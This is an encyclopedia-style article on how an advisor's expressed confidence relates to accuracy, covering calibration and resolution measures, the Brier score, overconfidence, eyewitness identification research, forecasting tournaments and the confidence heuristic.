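# Advisor confidence as a cue for expertise and its weak link to accuracy

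## How confidence and accuracy are measured in an advisor

An advisor's expressed confidence is how sure they say or show they are about their advice. Their accuracy is the share of their claims or forecasts that turn out to be right. Psychologists, economists and meteorologists have studied how closely the two are related, partly because people who lack better evidence tend to assume that a confident advisor is knowledgeable. Psychologists call this tendency the confidence heuristic.

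A patient goes to a doctor because the doctor knows more, but the same gap in knowledge leaves the patient unable to check the answer. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treated this as a practical question for the theory of knowledge, asking how a layperson should evaluate what experts say and decide which of two or more rivals is the most credible. A layperson who cannot redo the experts' reasoning can still look for cues such as credentials, a track record if anyone has kept one, or the agreement of other experts. Confidence is another cue, and the easiest to observe, since almost all advice comes with some sign of it.

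### The judge-advisor experiment

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from one design, the judge-advisor system. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, often a numerical one such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an advisor's answer and gives a revised answer of her own. Researchers measure how far she moved with a ratio called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

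If a person first estimates 200 km, the advisor says 300 km and she settles on 230 km, the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. People usually move less than halfway toward the advice. To measure the effect of confidence, an experimenter can keep the advice fixed, change only how sure the advisor appears, and compare the weights.

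The ratio is convenient but somewhat crude. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, describes it as treating the revised judgment as a weighted average of the prior belief and the advice. But a mean weight of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moved halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people ignored it and the other half adopted it completely.

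*A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles published between 2006 and 2020, about 82% of which used laboratory experiments. In a typical experiment, the advisor is an anonymous peer whom the judge did not choose to consult. The two have no past or future relationship, the decision takes minutes, and the stake is a small payment. Inside organisations, people know each other, a decision can run for months, and a bad one can damage someone's status or reputation. Laboratory experiments are good at isolating the effect of a single cue, but they remove most of what would give an advisor a reason to exaggerate and most of what would let a listener track the advisor's accuracy.

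### Felt and expressed confidence

A judge sees only the confidence an advisor expresses, which may differ from the confidence the advisor feels. In a brain-imaging experiment reported in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, 28 people judged whether a field of dots was drifting left or right and then stated their confidence on a six-point scale. Each worked with four simulated partners who were as accurate as the participant but differed in average confidence. Whoever stated the higher confidence decided for both, so the best policy was to match the partner's average level. A participant who always stated more would override the partner even when the partner was right and the participant was wrong. When the dots were equally clear, participants stated more confidence with a confident partner than with a cautious one.

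That experiment gave people a reason to report more or less confidence than they felt. Friedemann, Bang and Yeung (2025), in *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, tried to find out when felt confidence changes too. On some trials they offered a second look at the stimulus before a final choice, reasoning that people who feel sure have less use for one. This is an indirect measure of felt confidence, but a better one than asking people again. In two experiments, with 29 and 59 participants, stated confidence moved towards the partner's. When participants got no feedback on their answers, their requests for a second look changed as well, which suggests that the partner had affected how sure they felt. When they got feedback on every trial and the more confident answer counted for the pair, only their stated confidence changed.

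The change can also outlast the partnership. Birkbeck's *Confidence is contagious, scientists find* describes experiments on more than 200 people in which those who had worked beside a confident partner stayed more confident when they went back to deciding alone. So two advisors with the same evidence may state different confidence because they have worked with different partners. A study that records only stated confidence cannot distinguish an advisor who exaggerates from one who is sincerely overconfident. Listeners cannot distinguish them either, which is why most of the measures below concern expressed confidence.

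Advisors express confidence through numbers, words and manner. Numbers are the easiest to check, because if an advisor says "70%" often enough, anyone with the record can count how many of those claims came true. Words such as "probably" or "I'm fairly sure" are less precise, because different listeners attach different probabilities to them. Manner (voice, posture, who speaks first) is less precise still. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) ask whether a colleague's loud voice means 60%, 70% or 95% confidence. Often it is unclear even which claim the loud voice applies to.

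Listeners nonetheless readily judge confidence from how someone speaks. The review *Paralinguistic Features Communicated through Voice can Affect Appraisals of Confidence* reports that confident speakers talk faster and louder, with lower voices and a falling pitch at the end of the sentence, and that listeners take the same features as signs of confidence. In *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) tested such features separately from speakers' own habits. They randomly altered the pitch, loudness and length of nonsense words, played 880 pairs to each of 20 French-speaking listeners and asked which of the two sounded more certain. Falling intonation was among the features that made a voice sound more certain, and in a separate session nearly the same pattern made a voice sound honest. Goupil and colleagues suspect that the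 signs of doubt are by-products of mental effort, so a speaker may show them unintentionally. Speakers may also deliberately imitate the sound of effortless speech.

### Accuracy, calibration and resolution

If an advisor states his confidence as a number, we can measure his calibration and resolution as well as his accuracy. Calibration is how closely his stated confidence matches how often he is right. If he is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the claims he makes with 70% confidence are true. Resolution is how well differences in his confidence separate his right answers from his wrong ones.

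Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, uses two invented market analysts to distinguish calibration from resolution. When Analyst A gives a 20% chance that a stock will rise, it rises 20% of the time, and when he says 70%, it rises 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, the stock always rises, and when he says 70%, it never does. Analyst A is perfectly calibrated. Analyst B is very badly calibrated, but an investor who bought when he said 20% and sold when he said 70% could make a lot of money. Yates concluded that resolution is the more fundamental skill, because it is the ability to tell occasions apart, while calibration is the ability to put the right number on each group of occasions. He thought that psychologists of his day focused on calibration largely because it looks right on a graph.

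The investor can profit from Analyst B only after seeing enough of B's record to notice that B's numbers are reversed. A newcomer who trusted them would lose money. The usual formula for resolution does not penalize this reversal. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier whose predictions are exactly inverted gets the highest possible resolution. A listener with no record to consult needs an advisor whose confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

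### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence, in the sense that matters most for advice, is stated confidence that exceeds the rate of being right. The research literature has used the word more loosely. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, sorted the empirical studies and found three meanings:

- **Overestimation** is thinking that one did better than one did. A student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three has overestimated. About 64% of the studies examined this.
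- **Overplacement** is wrongly thinking that one did better than others, as when a student guesses that she came top and half the class beat her. About 5% did.
- **Overprecision** is being too sure that one's belief is correct. Asked for a range that they are 90% certain contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that such intervals hold the true answer less than half the time. About 31% did.

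Task difficulty has opposite effects on overestimation and overplacement. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy attribute this pattern to imperfect information. Suppose everyone expects to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it turns out to be easy and everyone scores 9. A quiz-taker has a rough sense that she did well, so she guesses 8 for herself. She knows less about the others, so she stays closer to her original expectation and guesses 7 for them. She has underestimated her own score and overplaced herself without being vain.

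The most popular method of measuring confidence does not separate overestimation from overprecision. People answer a question with two possible answers ("absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone") and then give the probability, from 50% to 100%, that their answer is right. A probability that is too high counts as both overestimation and overprecision. Roughly 74% of the studies of overestimation used this method, and the same problem arises when an advisor says he is 90% sure of a claim. Overplacement is separate, because an advisor may think he is the best analyst in the firm and still give sensible odds on each forecast.

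### The Brier score

The commonest single measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $f_i$ and the outcome $d_i$, where $d_i$ is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - d_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster scores 0 by being certain and right every time, 1 by being certain and wrong every time, and 0.25 by giving every event a 50% chance.

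The score mixes calibration with resolution, but a little algebra separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Put all the forecasts made at the same stated level $p_k$ into one group, and let $q_k$ be the share of that group that came true. The mean squared error within the group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)p_k^2 = (p_k - q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

On the right, $(p_k - q_k)^2$ is calibration error, the gap between what the advisor said and what happened. The remainder, $q_k(1-q_k)$, is small when the group consists almost wholly of right claims or almost wholly of wrong ones. Now average over the groups, weighting each by its share $w_k$ of all the forecasts, and write $\bar{y}$ for the overall share that came true. The remainder splits again, and the result is

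$$\text{Brier} = C - R + U$$

Here $C = \sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the calibration error averaged over the groups. Resolution is $R = \sum_k w_k(\bar{y}-q_k)^2$, which is larger when the groups' success rates differ more from the overall rate. The last term, $U = \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, is outcome uncertainty.

Meteorologists call the calibration term "reliability". Resolution carries a minus sign because it lowers the score.

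Replacing $q_k$ with a forecaster's true belief in the same algebra shows that his expected Brier score is lowest, and so best, when he states that belief. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that stating any other number makes the expected score worse, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. Developers of AI systems have used such rules as training rewards.

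Outcome uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall rate every time, and comparisons that leave it out can mislead. Yates imagines two diagnosticians who score 0.13 and 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first doctor's patients had the disease, so she would have scored 0.09 by stating 10% for each of them, which is better than she did with her own judgments. The rate among the second doctor's patients was 45%, so he would have scored 0.2475 by stating 45% each time, which is worse than his actual score.

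With advice, the outcome is usually "this claim was right", so the overall rate is the advisor's own accuracy. The outcome-uncertainty term therefore varies with how much each advisor knows, and the cleanest comparison between advisors holds accuracy fixed.

### Three advisors with the same accuracy

Suppose Ann, Bill and Cora each make 40 forecasts and get 28 right, an accuracy of 70%. Ann says she is 70% confident every time, and Bill says 95% every time. Cora says 85% on 20 forecasts, of which 17 come true, and 55% on the other 20, of which 11 come true.

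| Advisor | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Bill | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.2725 |
| Cora | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.21 | 0.1875 |

Ann and Bill differ only in calibration. Bill's stated confidence is 25 percentage points above his rate of being right, and the gap between their scores is the square of 0.25. He would have scored better by saying 50% every time. A client can learn the right odds from Ann's figure, but she gives the same figure for every claim, so it doesn't help the client decide which to act on. A client who can act on only 20 of Ann's or Bill's forecasts has to pick blindly and can expect 14 to be right. Only resolution makes confidence useful for that choice, and Cora's forecasts have it. Her client can act on the 20 she marked at 85%, and 17 of those are right.

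Cora's confidence would sort claims just as well if she exaggerated it. If she said 99% where she now says 85%, and 80% where she now says 55%, her calibration error would rise to about 0.041 and her Brier score to about 0.229, worse than Ann's. The client who picks the 20 claims she is surest of would still get 17 right. A Brier score on its own can therefore rank advisors in the wrong order for someone who wants to sort claims. It can also mislead about calibration. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (2024), which applies the same split to language models' stated confidence, warns that a lower score may reflect higher resolution and no better calibration.

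Psychologists often measure resolution in other ways. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses two of them. One is the difference between a person's average confidence when right and when wrong. Cora's averages are 73% and 62.5%, a difference of 10.5 percentage points. The other is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma, a correlation computed over all pairs of one right and one wrong forecast made at different confidence levels. In Cora's record, the right forecast has the higher confidence in 153 of these pairs and the lower in 33, so gamma is (153 − 33)/186, or about 0.65. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, caution that response biases can distort simple correlations between confidence and accuracy, and they review alternatives from signal detection theory.

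### Which claim, and which advisor

Cora's confidence helps a client who already has her as an advisor judge which of her claims to trust. Confidence doesn't help a client choose between Bill and Ann, because Bill sounds far surer but is right exactly as often. A client can also sometimes use confidence to choose between advisors but not to sort their claims. If one advisor says 90% to everything and is right 90% of the time, and another says 60% to everything and is right 60% of the time, the more confident advisor is the better one. But neither has any resolution, so their confidence doesn't show which of their own claims are more likely to be right.

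Yates measured both relationships in one set of data. He asked 38 students and faculty members to forecast 20 college basketball games and to rate their knowledge of the teams in each. Within each person, the correlation between rated knowledge of a game and the Brier score for that game averaged −0.007. Across people, the correlation between average rated knowledge and average Brier score was 0.058. Both are indistinguishable from zero, so these amateurs' ratings of their own knowledge did not identify the better forecasts or the better forecasters. They did move their forecasts towards 50% when they felt ignorant. Yates acknowledged that trained professionals might do better.

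The correlation between confidence and accuracy can be calculated across one advisor's claims or across different advisors, and the two results can differ. The first is useful for deciding which of the advisor's claims to believe, and the second for deciding whom to hire. A study that pools the claims of many advisors into a single correlation mixes the two.

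## How closely confidence tracks accuracy

More confident people are right more often on average, but the difference is usually small. Confidence tends to be more useful for comparing one person's claims with each other than for choosing between people, because people differ in how readily they say they are sure.

### Comparing different people

Jin, Verhaeghen and Rahnev (2022), in *Across-subject correlation between confidence and accuracy*, pooled 213 datasets from a public archive of experiments. Most of the 9,132 participants had done simple laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a pattern tilted or whether a word had appeared on a list. They typically gave several hundred answers each and rated their confidence in every one. Jin and colleagues averaged each participant's accuracy and confidence, then correlated the two averages across the participants in each dataset. The overall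 correlation was 0.22.

If average confidence and average accuracy are both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 between them means that the more confident of two randomly chosen people is also the more accurate about 57% of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that someone with nothing else to go on should follow the more confident of two friends. This advice is sound, but it improves on choosing at random by only seven percentage points.

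Professional training doesn't seem to strengthen the link. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians made psychological judgments, such as a diagnosis or a patient's risk of violence, and rated their confidence. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.15. Miller and colleagues considered this mildly encouraging because scholars had almost universally advised clinicians to temper their confidence, and the result was evidence that confidence carried at least some information.

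Confidence can correlate weakly with accuracy across people even when each person's confidence is informative. Jin and colleagues explain that the correlation depends on whether people share the same bias. If everyone overstates their confidence by 20 percentage points, the better performers still give the higher ratings. If some people overstate and others understate, their ratings are no longer comparable. Stanciu and Fiser (2022), in *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers*, give the example of two classmates who both scored 70% on the last maths test. One says she is 90% sure she can solve a new equation, and the other says 70%. But after the last test, the first thought she had got everything right, while the second guessed 60%. After correcting for these biases, the less confident classmate is more likely to solve the equation, with about an 80% chance compared with about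 60% for the other.

The link is weak partly because of how people read the confidence scale. In Jin and colleagues' data, the correlation was 0.26 when participants chose from a fixed set of confidence levels but only 0.08 when they used a continuous scale, perhaps because a continuous scale leaves more room for personal interpretation. The correlation was also higher for memory tasks (0.35) than for perceptual ones (0.13). Jin and colleagues suspect this is because people have had a lot of practice telling each other how sure they are of a memory, but almost none doing so for faint patterns on a screen.

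Confidence also depends on temperament. Lazar Stankov and other psychologists have found that people who give high confidence ratings on one test tend to give high ratings on very different tests, even where their scores don't justify it. A listener can't tell how much of a stranger's high confidence comes from the evidence and how much from personality.

### Comparing one person's answers

When a listener compares two claims by the same person, that person's habit of overstatement largely cancels out. Clinicians given medical probability problems, for instance, were overconfident overall but still more confident in the answers they got right. Yates's basketball forecasters, however, rated their knowledge of each game, and those ratings had no relation to how well they forecast it.

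Even when confidence rises and falls with accuracy, the change may be too small to notice. In one experiment, 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. At each stage of a case, from the patient's history to definitive test results, the physicians listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

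A patient usually hears a doctor's opinion on only one case, and a doctor whose confidence is 6.4 out of 10 sounds much like one whose confidence is 7.2. The more confident physicians also requested fewer additional tests, so misplaced confidence can remove a chance to catch the error. Four cases can't show how often doctors see patients as puzzling as the harder two. A rating of 7 out of 10 also isn't quite the same as a stated probability of 70%, but 6.4 seems too high for an accuracy of 6% on any reasonable reading of the scale.

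People are overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than the difficulty does. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. Moore and Healy's explanation of quiz scores also applies here. Someone with only a rough sense of how hard a question is will stay close to their usual level of confidence.

Part of the effect is a statistical artefact. Peter Juslin and colleagues argued in 2000 that researchers who pick out the questions with the lowest scores also pick out those on which people happened to be unlucky, which exaggerates the overconfidence. On questions with two possible answers, the confidence scale starts at 50%, so anyone who scores below 50% on a hard set will necessarily appear overconfident. Neither point explains much of the internists' result, because earlier work had already established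 how hard the cases were and the confidence scale started at 0.

### When the more confident person is more often wrong

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, found that people are more confident when they give the answer that most people give, whether or not it is right. On questions that most people get right, those who are right are therefore more confident than those who are wrong, but the reverse is true on questions that most people get wrong. For example, when asked whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, many people confidently say Sydney.

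Koriat proposes that people draw a few considerations from a stock they largely share (Sydney is bigger, and they hear about it more). They choose the answer that most of these considerations favour, and the more the considerations agree, the more confident they feel.

Suppose 70% of the shared considerations favour answer A and each person draws three. About 78% of people will choose A, and 44% of those will have drawn three that all favour A. Of the 22% who choose B, only 12.5% will have drawn three that all favour B. People who choose A are therefore more confident on average, whether or not A is correct.

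Many people follow the more confident of two people without thinking about it. Earlier experiments by Bahrami and colleagues had shown that pairs who talk freely give more weight to whichever partner is surer, and usually do better than either would alone. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired up the answers of people who had never spoken to each other and took the more confident answer each time. This alone improved accuracy on ordinary questions, but it reduced accuracy on misleading ones, where taking the less confident answer worked better.

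The invented example above gives the following chances of a right answer, if a coin toss settles cases where the two are equally confident:

| Type of question | One person alone | The more confident of two |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (A is right) | 78% | 84% |
| Misleading (A is wrong) | 22% | 16% |

On a test with four ordinary questions for every misleading one, the rule raises the score from 67% to 70%. It is therefore reasonable for everyday questions, where common beliefs are mostly true, but bad for questions chosen because the obvious answer is wrong. Listeners often can't tell which kind of question they have.

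*The Curious Complexity between Confidence and Accuracy in Reports from Memory*, a review of methods for studying this relationship, reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy can turn negative when people judge events that resemble the one they saw.

### Eyewitnesses at the first lineup

In a photo lineup, the police show a witness a suspect among five or more "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. Several American courts now tell jurors to put little faith in a witness's confidence, or no longer tell them to consider it. The courts relied on studies that correlated confidence with accuracy. Early studies mostly found correlations between 0 and 0.2, and a 1995 meta-analysis found 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone out.

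Wixted and Wells (2017) argued in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* that a correlation is the wrong measure for a court, because it can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated. The correlation depends heavily on how widely confidence varies. Suppose half of the witnesses say 70% and are right 70% of the time, and the other half say 90% and are right 90% of the time. The correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.25. If two equally well-calibrated groups had said 10% and 90%, it would be 0.8.

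Wixted and Wells reanalysed 15 experiments in which people watched a staged crime and then tried to identify the culprit in a lineup. They excluded witnesses who picked a filler, someone the police already know is innocent, because a jury needs to know how likely a suspect is to be guilty when a witness identifies him with a given level of confidence. Witnesses who picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence were right 63.7% of the time, and those with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time. About half of the lineups contained the culprit, so the least confident witnesses did only slightly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

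Each witness in these experiments made only one or a few identifications, so the results mainly compare different people, yet the link between confidence and accuracy is strong. A likely reason is that witnesses differ enormously in how good their evidence is. One recognises a face at once while another sees a vague resemblance, and such differences can outweigh differences in temperament. Jin and colleagues averaged over hundreds of answers per person, which removes most of the variation from one answer to the next and increases the relative influence of temperament.

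Field data show the same pattern. In a study with the Houston Police Department, real witnesses made 89 high-confidence identifications, 72 of the suspect and 17 of a filler. Each lineup had one suspect and five fillers, so if an innocent suspect is as likely to be picked as any one filler, about three of the 72 suspects were innocent, and about 96% of the high-confidence suspect identifications were correct.

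Wixted and Wells restrict their claim to the first test of a witness's memory, under conditions they call "pristine". Under these conditions, the lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is and warns the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness states her confidence immediately.

When the lineup is unfair, confident witnesses do much worse. In one experiment the "innocent suspect" was a photograph of the culprit with slightly altered features, and accuracy among highly confident witnesses fell to about 70%. As with Koriat's misleading questions, the evidence leads many witnesses to the same wrong answer.

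Confidence at trial is a much poorer guide to accuracy. In 1985 Jennifer Thompson confidently identified Ronald Cotton in court as the man who had raped her, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. At the first photo lineup she had hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." The police encouraged her, and her confidence grew. Witnesses whose confidence has grown tend to remember having been sure all along, so asking them later how sure they were at first doesn't solve the problem.

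### Objections to the eyewitness result

Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, agree that a hesitant first identification is a warning sign, but think that Wixted and others have overstated how reliable confident ones are. One of their objections concerns the DNA exonerations that Wixted and others had cited as evidence that mistaken witnesses were nearly always unsure at first. Garrett, who had compiled those cases, found trial records for 161 of them, and witnesses in only 34 testified that they had been uncertain at first. In most cases nobody had recorded the witness's initial confidence.

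According to BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted*, Wixted's team reviewed a larger set of more than 900 exonerations in 2025 and found reports of the first identification in 208. In 18 of these the witness was confident and wrong. In the other 190 the witness hesitated, chose a filler or said that the culprit wasn't there. This only partly answers the complaint about missing records. Every case in the set is a mistake, so the figures show how often witnesses in mistaken cases were confident at first, but a jury needs to know how often confident witnesses are mistaken. A witness's early hesitation or failure to pick the suspect may also have been more likely to appear in the records, because prosecutors had to explain it at trial.

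Berkowitz and colleagues also point out that the first lineup may not be the first test of the witness's memory. A shop assistant who sees an arrested man's photograph in the newspaper may later pick him out of a lineup with great confidence because of that photograph, and no lineup procedure, however fair, can undo its influence.

A third dispute is about witnesses who had a poor view. In *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, Wixted and Mickes (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 6,230 people saw a culprit at simulated distances of 10 to 210 feet. High-confidence identifications were about 97% accurate overall and 89% accurate at the longest distance. The share of participants who made a high-confidence identification of a suspect fell more sharply, from a third at 10 feet to fewer than 3% at 210 feet. In another experiment, high-confidence identifications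 at 20 metres were only 63% accurate, but that figure is based on 19 identifications among 1,194 participants.

Wixted and Mickes's explanation for this is that witnesses know when they had a bad view and require a stronger match before they say they are sure. The internists did not adjust their confidence in this way. Perhaps a witness can easily tell that she was far away, while a physician whose case looks like a common disease has no sign that it is hard.

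Critics reply that the adjustment is imperfect. In *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) showed 1,055 children and adults a staged theft through virtual-reality headsets. High confidence did not predict high accuracy after either a short or a long view. Too few adults were highly confident for the researchers to plot their results, so the finding mainly concerns children. Berkowitz and colleagues cite work in which people who are poor at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. If confident errors are rare overall, a court can still put some trust in confident witnesses as a group, but it should trust a particular witness less than the average figure suggests if it knows she had a terrible view.

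The last two objections are practical. The first is that confidence is a weaker sign of accuracy when few of the suspects shown to witnesses are guilty. Wixted and Wells estimate that if 35% of lineups contain the culprit, as a statistical model suggests for Houston, high-confidence identifications are still right about 90% of the time, but they become increasingly unsafe as the share of such lineups falls below 35%. The second is that many police forces don't follow the recommended procedures. *Reasons to doubt the reliability of eyewitness memory* cites a survey of more than 600 American agencies, in which fewer than a third routinely kept the officer running the lineup ignorant of the suspect's identity or asked witnesses how confident they were. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) caution that evidence that confidence is informative under good procedures doesn't show that it is worthless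 under poor ones.

Opinion has moved towards Wixted and Wells. BBC Science Focus reports that 90% of memory experts in a recent survey agreed that a witness's confidence can be informative if the police use best practices and record it immediately. Elizabeth Loftus, who pioneered the study of contaminated memories, still thinks Wixted overstates how accurate memory is. But she and Garrett joined Wixted and Wells in urging police to test a witness's memory of a suspect only once, in a paper described in the Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done*.

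### Forecasters who get feedback

Some professionals learn to state confidence that closely matches their accuracy. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) cite earlier findings that meteorologists, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers are well calibrated in their own fields. All three groups get clear, regular feedback and many chances to learn from it.

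The American weather service has published probabilities of rain since 1965, and when its forecasters say 70%, it rains about 70% of the time. Forecasters make new predictions each day and find out within a day or so whether it rained, so one who sees rain after only 60% of her 80% forecasts can adjust. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never find out, and so may not learn to adjust her confidence.

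American intelligence agencies sponsored a series of political forecasting tournaments in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Confidence seems less likely to track accuracy in this field, because the questions vary and the answers can take months. The organisers used the Brier score, which penalises exaggerated confidence.

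Don Moore and colleagues analysed three years of these forecasts in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (2017). They found that confidence exceeded accuracy by only about 3 percentage points, and by about 1 point among forecasters who were trained and worked in teams.

Each year the organisers put the top 2% of participants, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. The superforecasters' scores then improved, whereas they should have fallen back towards the average if luck had put them at the top. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters also drew finer distinctions on the probability scale than other forecasters did. Finer distinctions can improve resolution as well as calibration if they reflect real differences in likelihood.

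These are favourable conditions, and the volunteers had entered a contest that rewarded accuracy. The organisers also identified the superforecasters by their scores, not by how sure they sounded. Good calibration in one field does not guarantee it in another. A meteorologist may be very well calibrated about rain but overconfident about the stock market.

### When confidence is a usable cue

Confidence is most informative when the advisor can sense how good her evidence is and states her confidence before other people's reactions have changed it. It helps to ask what the confidence is based on. An advisor may say "I saw him from across the table" or "he looks like the man in the newspaper" with the same certainty, but the second is much weaker evidence. It also helps to ask how often people with similar evidence turn out to be wrong, since an advisor misled by a deceptive case may notice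 nothing unusual about it.

A listener choosing between two advisors also needs to know that both use words or numbers in roughly the same way to express confidence. Finding this out usually requires a record of each advisor's past claims, and a listener with that record can check their accuracy directly.

Low confidence is often a more reliable cue than high confidence. Wixted and Wells note that a low-confidence eyewitness identification is error-prone however the police ran the lineup, while a high-confidence one is trustworthy only if they ran it properly. The main exception is misleading questions, which a hesitant minority may answer correctly.

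## Why people prefer confident advisors

A listener who doesn't know an advisor's track record still has to decide how far to believe him. Listeners who use the confidence heuristic assume that knowledge makes people surer of what they say, so they infer that the more confident of two advisors probably knows more. Most people never put this reasoning into words.

An advisor who sounds sure doesn't necessarily know the answer, because temperament, practice and the wish to make a sale can also make someone sound sure. The strength of confidence as evidence of knowledge depends on how much more often knowledgeable advisors sound sure than ignorant ones do. Suppose half of all advisors know the answer to a question, and 80% of those who know it sound sure, compared with 50% of those who don't. Among 100 advisors, 40 know the answer and sound sure, while 25 sound sure without knowing it. Hearing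 an advisor sound sure should therefore raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the advisor knows the answer from 50% to about 62%. If ignorant advisors sounded sure as often as knowledgeable ones, an advisor's confidence wouldn't help the listener judge whether the advisor knew the answer.

### When the argument is sound

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995, in a purely theoretical game theory paper. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, illustrate it with two friends, Ava and Ben, choosing between a Thai restaurant and a pasta restaurant. Both would enjoy the Thai one more, and the worst outcome for both is to disagree and miss the meal. Ava's sister has eaten at both places and much preferred the Thai food. Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably state her preference with more confidence, and Ben does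 well to follow it even if she never mentions her sister.

Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that two people deciding together can reach the best joint decision by following the more confident person. This works if both share an interest in finding the best option and each expresses confidence in proportion to how good their information is.

A simple calculation shows why the rule works. Suppose the two restaurants seem equally good at the outset. Ava then gets evidence that makes her 80% sure the Thai one is better, and Ben gets separate evidence that makes him 60% sure the pasta one is. If both figures are well calibrated, Ava's evidence gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the Thai restaurant and Ben's gives odds of 1.5 to 1 against it. Together they give odds of 4 to 1.5, or a 73% chance that Ava is right. In general, if Ava states a probability $p_A$ for one option and Ben states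 $p_B$ for the other, the odds that Ava is right are

$$\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

These odds exceed 1 exactly when $p_A$ is larger than $p_B$. Two honest, well-calibrated people who disagree can therefore pick the likelier option by comparing how sure they are, without explaining their evidence to each other.

A common interest removes the reason to exaggerate. If Ben said 90% when he felt 60%, Ava would give way and they would both probably get a worse meal. Pulford and colleagues contrast the friends with a used-car dealer who confidently tells a customer that a car is good for at least five more years. The dealer profits from the sale whatever condition the car is in, so he has reason to sound equally sure about every car. The customer therefore can't judge the car by his confidence, even though he may know far more about it than she does.

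Listeners make some allowance for conflicting interests. Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, describes an experiment by Watson and Morgan in which advisors and the people they advised either cooperated or competed. People sensibly took much less advice when they were competing, since competing advisors were more likely to mislead them. But many real advisors have mixed motives. A financial advisor on commission, for example, wants his client to do well and also wants her to buy. Pulford and colleagues leave it to future research whether the confidence heuristic works the same way in such cases.

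The other condition, that people express their confidence honestly, is also doubtful. Thomas and McFadyen treated this honesty as a social norm, and Pulford and colleagues add that it may be automatic or even instinctive. But even honest people use the confidence scale differently, so the more confident of two advisors may not have the better information.

### Testing the premises on pairs

Pulford and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether people who know more are more confident, and whether that confidence persuades others. In the first, two students sat on either side of a low partition with the same nine photographs of suspects. Each also had a composite picture of the culprit, hidden from the other student and made with the software that British police forces use. One student's composite closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none of them. The pair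 talked for up to two minutes, and then each chose a face. Each student earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if they chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

The later experiments replaced the faces with a simpler task. The students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. One student's target was close in size to one of the shapes, while the other student's target was midway between them. The students didn't know that their targets differed.

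| Experiment | Participants | Average confidence (strong / weak evidence) | Partner with strong evidence prevailed | Partner with weak evidence prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 56 | 70 / 57 | 61% | 32% |
| Shapes | 82 | 84 / 68 | 86% | 8% |
| Shapes, in person or by message | 78 | 82 / 71 | 85% | 10% |

Participants with better evidence were more confident in all three experiments, consistent with the heuristic's first premise. In the face experiment, the gap in confidence was probably larger before the partners talked than the table shows, because the students rated their confidence afterward, when the better-informed partner had already reassured the other. In a pilot study, people who judged the composites alone were about 71% confident when a good composite led them to the right face, and about 38% confident when a poor one led them to a wrong face.

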